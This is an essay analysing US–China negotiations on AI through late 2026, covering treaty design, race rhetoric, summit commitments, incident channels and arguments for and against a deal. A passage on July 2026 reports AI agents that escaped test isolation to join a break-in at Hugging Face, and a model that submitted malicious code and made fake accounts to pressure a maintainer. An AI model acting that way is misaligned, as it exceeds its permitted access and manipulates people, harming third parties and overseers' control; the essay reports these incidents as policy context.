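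That notice period would give less protection against another member than against an outsider. A country that left the naval treaty still had to build its battleships, but one that left a compute cap might already own 100,000 chips doing permitted work, and could finish a training run of $10^{25}$ operations within three days after the notice period ended. Under the draft treaty of 2025, operators would have to switch off chips whose work inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. Governments could partly solve the problem by applying the same rule to a departing country's chips until the notice ran out, but the country would have to let the inspectors stay.

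## Rivalry and agreement on AI between the United States and China

By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to an American official, to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. They are not negotiating a cap on training compute, with or without inspectors. Even these agreements were a change, because the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject, a gap that Xiao (2026) found remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

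### Winning and losing, as the competitors put it

In July 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Washington Post* that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape AI, and that "there is no third option," although in the same essay he called for a continuing dialogue with China. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) based his policy towards China on Ronald Reagan's view of the Cold War, "We win, they lose," though Reagan also signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union.

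The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*, and in it the president called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In January of that year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chip controls would help decide whether only America and its allies had the most powerful models or China had them too.

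Chinese statements more often describe the rivalry as catching up. The government's 2017 plan for AI called the technology a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that China could not remain a follower forever. In September 2026 Xi told Trump that their governments could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese summary reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Each government presents itself as the responsible one and, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), sees the other as the problem.

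### Does talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. A government that hears its rival intends to win will put speed ahead of safety and distrust offers to cooperate. The rival sees this and does the same, which seems to confirm the talk of a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), finding little evidence that Beijing was racing towards superintelligence when Americans began saying it was. Chinese policy had concentrated on using AI in the economy.

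The Soviet order of 1948 to start work on a hydrogen bomb is a precedent, because it was partly a response to an American crash programme that did not exist. But such a mistaken belief can become accurate later. China now has strong reasons of its own to build powerful models and the chips to run them, and nobody can say how much of this it would have done if Washington had never spoken of a race or restricted chip exports.

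In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults to test whether "us or them" language turns the public against cooperation (*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, 2019). One group read a short nationalist message about keeping ahead of China, another read a warning that an arms race could lead to war, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. All respondents then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

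The nationalist message had little effect on either answer. The warning about war reduced support for military investment by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but did not significantly raise support for cooperation. Answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated, so many people wanted both an arms build-up and an agreement. The messages were short and the survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of race rhetoric. But it does suggest that American voters in 2018 did not see the choice as "us or them", even right after a message that framed it that way.

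### What the two governments have put in writing

Talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this mismatch to different aims, with Beijing treating the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, and Washington treating it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

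That November Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the affirmation. It required no concession from either side, since neither planned to let a machine decide, and it does not cover software that detects a missile launch or recommends a response. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy think a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and want the two countries to agree on red lines instead. The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office, mainly because of how Washington had staffed it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

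In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart an official dialogue. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected little from the first session beyond basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Officials discussed AI alongside trade that September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).

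The summit nevertheless produced written statements on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence (SI)" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints this text beside the Chinese version, which is nearly identical but says "AI" throughout. SI is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference matters less than it seems.

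Nobody has published the rules of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. They also do not define an incident. An American company that found its model breaking into other firms' computers might not want to tell its own government, let alone Beijing, and the two statements do not require it to. The 1963 hotline was simpler because it connected two governments that each controlled their own missiles.

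China's foreign ministry added that the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough, but quotes the Beijing analyst Wang Zichen, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make the new stability last. The Geneva channel had lacked that emphasis.

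### What officials said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and what they agreed about AI is known mostly from spoken remarks. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi, who wanted AI to stay under human control.

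The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, told CNBC about an understanding on military AI. His wording, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), changed as he spoke. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

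These promises would have different effects if, for example, a commander approved an attack and sent out a hundred drones that choose their own targets. The first version would forbid this unless a person was involved in each choice, while the third would permit it because a human launched the operation. Armies investing heavily in autonomous weapons could accept the third version far more easily than the first. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

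| Date | Commitment | Record | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements by both governments | AI that informs or advises the human |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Nearly identical statements by both governments | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| September 2026 | Memorandum on military crisis communications | Chinese foreign ministry statement | The text |
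| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's television interview | What they are |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | Which decisions, and how either side would check |

A spoken understanding can have some value. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–61 was based only on separate announcements. But nuclear tests were easy to define and detect, whereas satellites cannot show whether a person or a program chose a drone's target.

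### The case against a deal

Opponents of an agreement argue that Beijing would cheat, and that because it is behind, it would gain even if it complied. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a careful version of the first argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected governments to take the dangers of superintelligence seriously only when they also understood its military value. By then a lead of a few months might be decisive, so each side would fear that the other was about to break out of any agreement, and the agreement would collapse. He wanted the United States to secure a healthy lead and then offer China a deal.

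Aschenbrenner's argument fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which deals fail when cheating can succeed quickly. The Soviet germ weapons programme also shows that a closed state can cheat on a huge scale. The weak part of his argument is the last step, negotiating after the United States has gained a lead. If a lead of a few months is decisive, China has a strong reason to prevent it, and an offer to negotiate afterwards would look to Beijing much as the Baruch Plan looked to Stalin.

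Whether the side that is behind gains from a limit depends on the kind of limit. In 1964 Moscow refused a missile freeze because it would have kept the Soviet Union behind. A ceiling lets the side that is behind catch up. If the two governments capped training runs at ten times the size of China's largest, and American developers had already reached the cap, Chinese developers could keep scaling up while the Americans could not. An American official therefore has good reason to worry about a compute cap, but that reason does not apply to a freeze, an incident channel or a rule about who may launch an attack.

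Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using, but that human control over military operations had nothing to do with competition. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that his earlier speech in New York also combined continued rivalry with a promise to share methods of testing models.

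### The case for one

Supporters of a deal start from uncertainty about who would win. Suppose that winning the race is worth 5 to a country, losing is worth 0, and a limit that both keep is worth 3 to each. A country then does better by racing only if its chance of winning is above 60%. Both can prefer to race only if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120%, in which case at least one of them is too confident.

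A country that really is the favourite may still want to race. If America has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 4 to America and 1 to China. But a deal worth 4.2 to America and 1.8 to China would leave both better off, so in principle the leader's advantage is a reason for unequal terms. In practice, the two countries would have to agree on the odds. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, while Beijing has been holding back purchases of American chips and seems to expect its own industry to catch up.

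A race could also end with humans losing control of the AI they have built. If this is counted as a loss of 15 for each country and has a 5% chance of happening, a country needs a 79% chance of winning for racing to be worthwhile. If the chance of losing control is 10%, racing is not worthwhile even for a country certain to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument in words. Katzke and Futerman point out that anyone who believes superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify a race should also believe that losing control of it would be catastrophic. In their view, the two countries are therefore in a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

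The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. At a 1% danger, the threshold rises only from 60% to about 64%. The main question is therefore whether both governments believe that the danger is large and that it comes from AI itself, whoever builds it. A government that mainly fears its rival's AI will speed up instead. Bessent expressed both fears, but fear of the rival's AI seems to have more influence on American policy, since Washington tightened its chip rules in the same week as the Shenzhen summit.

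In *Multinational AGI Consortium*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make a more ambitious proposal to remove the race by building advanced AI in one place. Member states would jointly run a single secure laboratory, forbid everyone else to build such systems and share the benefits. The plan closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 and would simplify inspection in the same way. It also has the same weakness, because the leader would have to hand over its advantage at the start and a member could copy the finished model and leave.

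### Was 2026 a Cuban missile crisis?

In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced a model called Mythos, which alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the White House had shown little interest in reviving the AI dialogue before Mythos, but its officials then explored an emergency channel with China ahead of Trump's visit in May.

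More direct evidence of danger came in July. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a separate test that month, another Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

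The parallel with the 1962 missile crisis is partly right, since that crisis also led to a hotline before any agreement on weapons. But the July incidents did not start the talks, because Trump and Xi had agreed to them in May and an emergency channel was already under discussion. At most, the incidents made it easier to announce the channel in September, after prominent people had spent weeks calling for stricter rules.

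A bigger difference is that in October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the same danger at the same moment, and each had to give something up to end it. The incidents of July 2026 took place in American and British tests, and Xi had no decision to make about them. A reader in Beijing could as easily conclude that American companies were careless as that AI was dangerous for everyone. Alarm over Mythos was more widely shared, but it was about what a new model could do. The nearest Cold War comparison may be the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which frightened Americans into spending far more on missiles.

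A shared shock could come from a cyberattack by AI, which Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns each country could mistake for a deliberate escalation by the other. The incident channel would be most useful in that case. Creating it before such an event gives the two governments an advantage that Kennedy and Khrushchev did not have, as long as each side answers when the other calls.

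### Scientists and the sharing of safety methods

Unofficial contact continued while the governments were not talking. Brookings, an American research institute, and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. One American participant, identified as Edelman in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), says the dialogue rests on a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". In a second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing in March 2024 and set out red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval. They began their statement by recalling how scientists and governments had cooperated to avert nuclear war.

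The effect of these meetings is as hard to show as that of Pugwash. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had discussed military AI for years before the Lima statement, so it plausibly had some influence. Chinese participants seem to want much the same modest steps as the governments. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The Tsinghua centre regards unofficial talks as a supplement that can eventually support official ones.

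The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks for warheads. Jeffrey Ding's history of these locks suggests that the United States might also tell China how to keep a powerful model under control, because an uncontrolled Chinese model could harm Americans too. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

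A lock on a warhead does not change the force of its explosion, but AI safety methods are harder to separate from capability. When developers trained language models on human ratings of their answers, partly as a safety measure, the models also became much more useful, and that training made chatbots a commercial success. A method that keeps an AI agent reliably on its task would be as useful to an army as to a safety researcher, so sharing it could strengthen a rival.

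*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) asks whether cooperating on each kind of research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. It finds verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable. Safety tests differ in how much sharing them would reveal. Telling Chinese developers that they should check whether a model helps people make a pathogen reveals almost nothing, and resembles the 1962 conversations about permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Handing over the test itself could reveal which steps American experts consider hardest. Scholars in both countries already see small groups with such knowledge as a shared danger, so a list of what to test for may be the closest thing to a PAL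 that the two governments could exchange soon.

### Miami and Manchester

Trump and Xi could next put the Shenzhen understandings in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they plan their fourth meeting of the year. AI will compete for their attention with an unfinished tariff deal and a trade truce that expires on 10 January. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the analyst George Chen says both sides may prefer to begin with something easy, such as farm trade, partly to build trust.

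Both leaders are currently willing to sign agreements, but much depends on the two men. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi, there would never be a problem. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists changing politics in Washington among the threats to the détente. The two governments did agree in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

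On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China have already agreed with each other on versions of the first two. Independent checks would be new for both, and Trump's opposition to strong regulation makes them the hardest part to keep in the text. But a G20 agreement could include countries that a bilateral deal leaves out, and the absence of such countries helped to end both the INF Treaty and New START.
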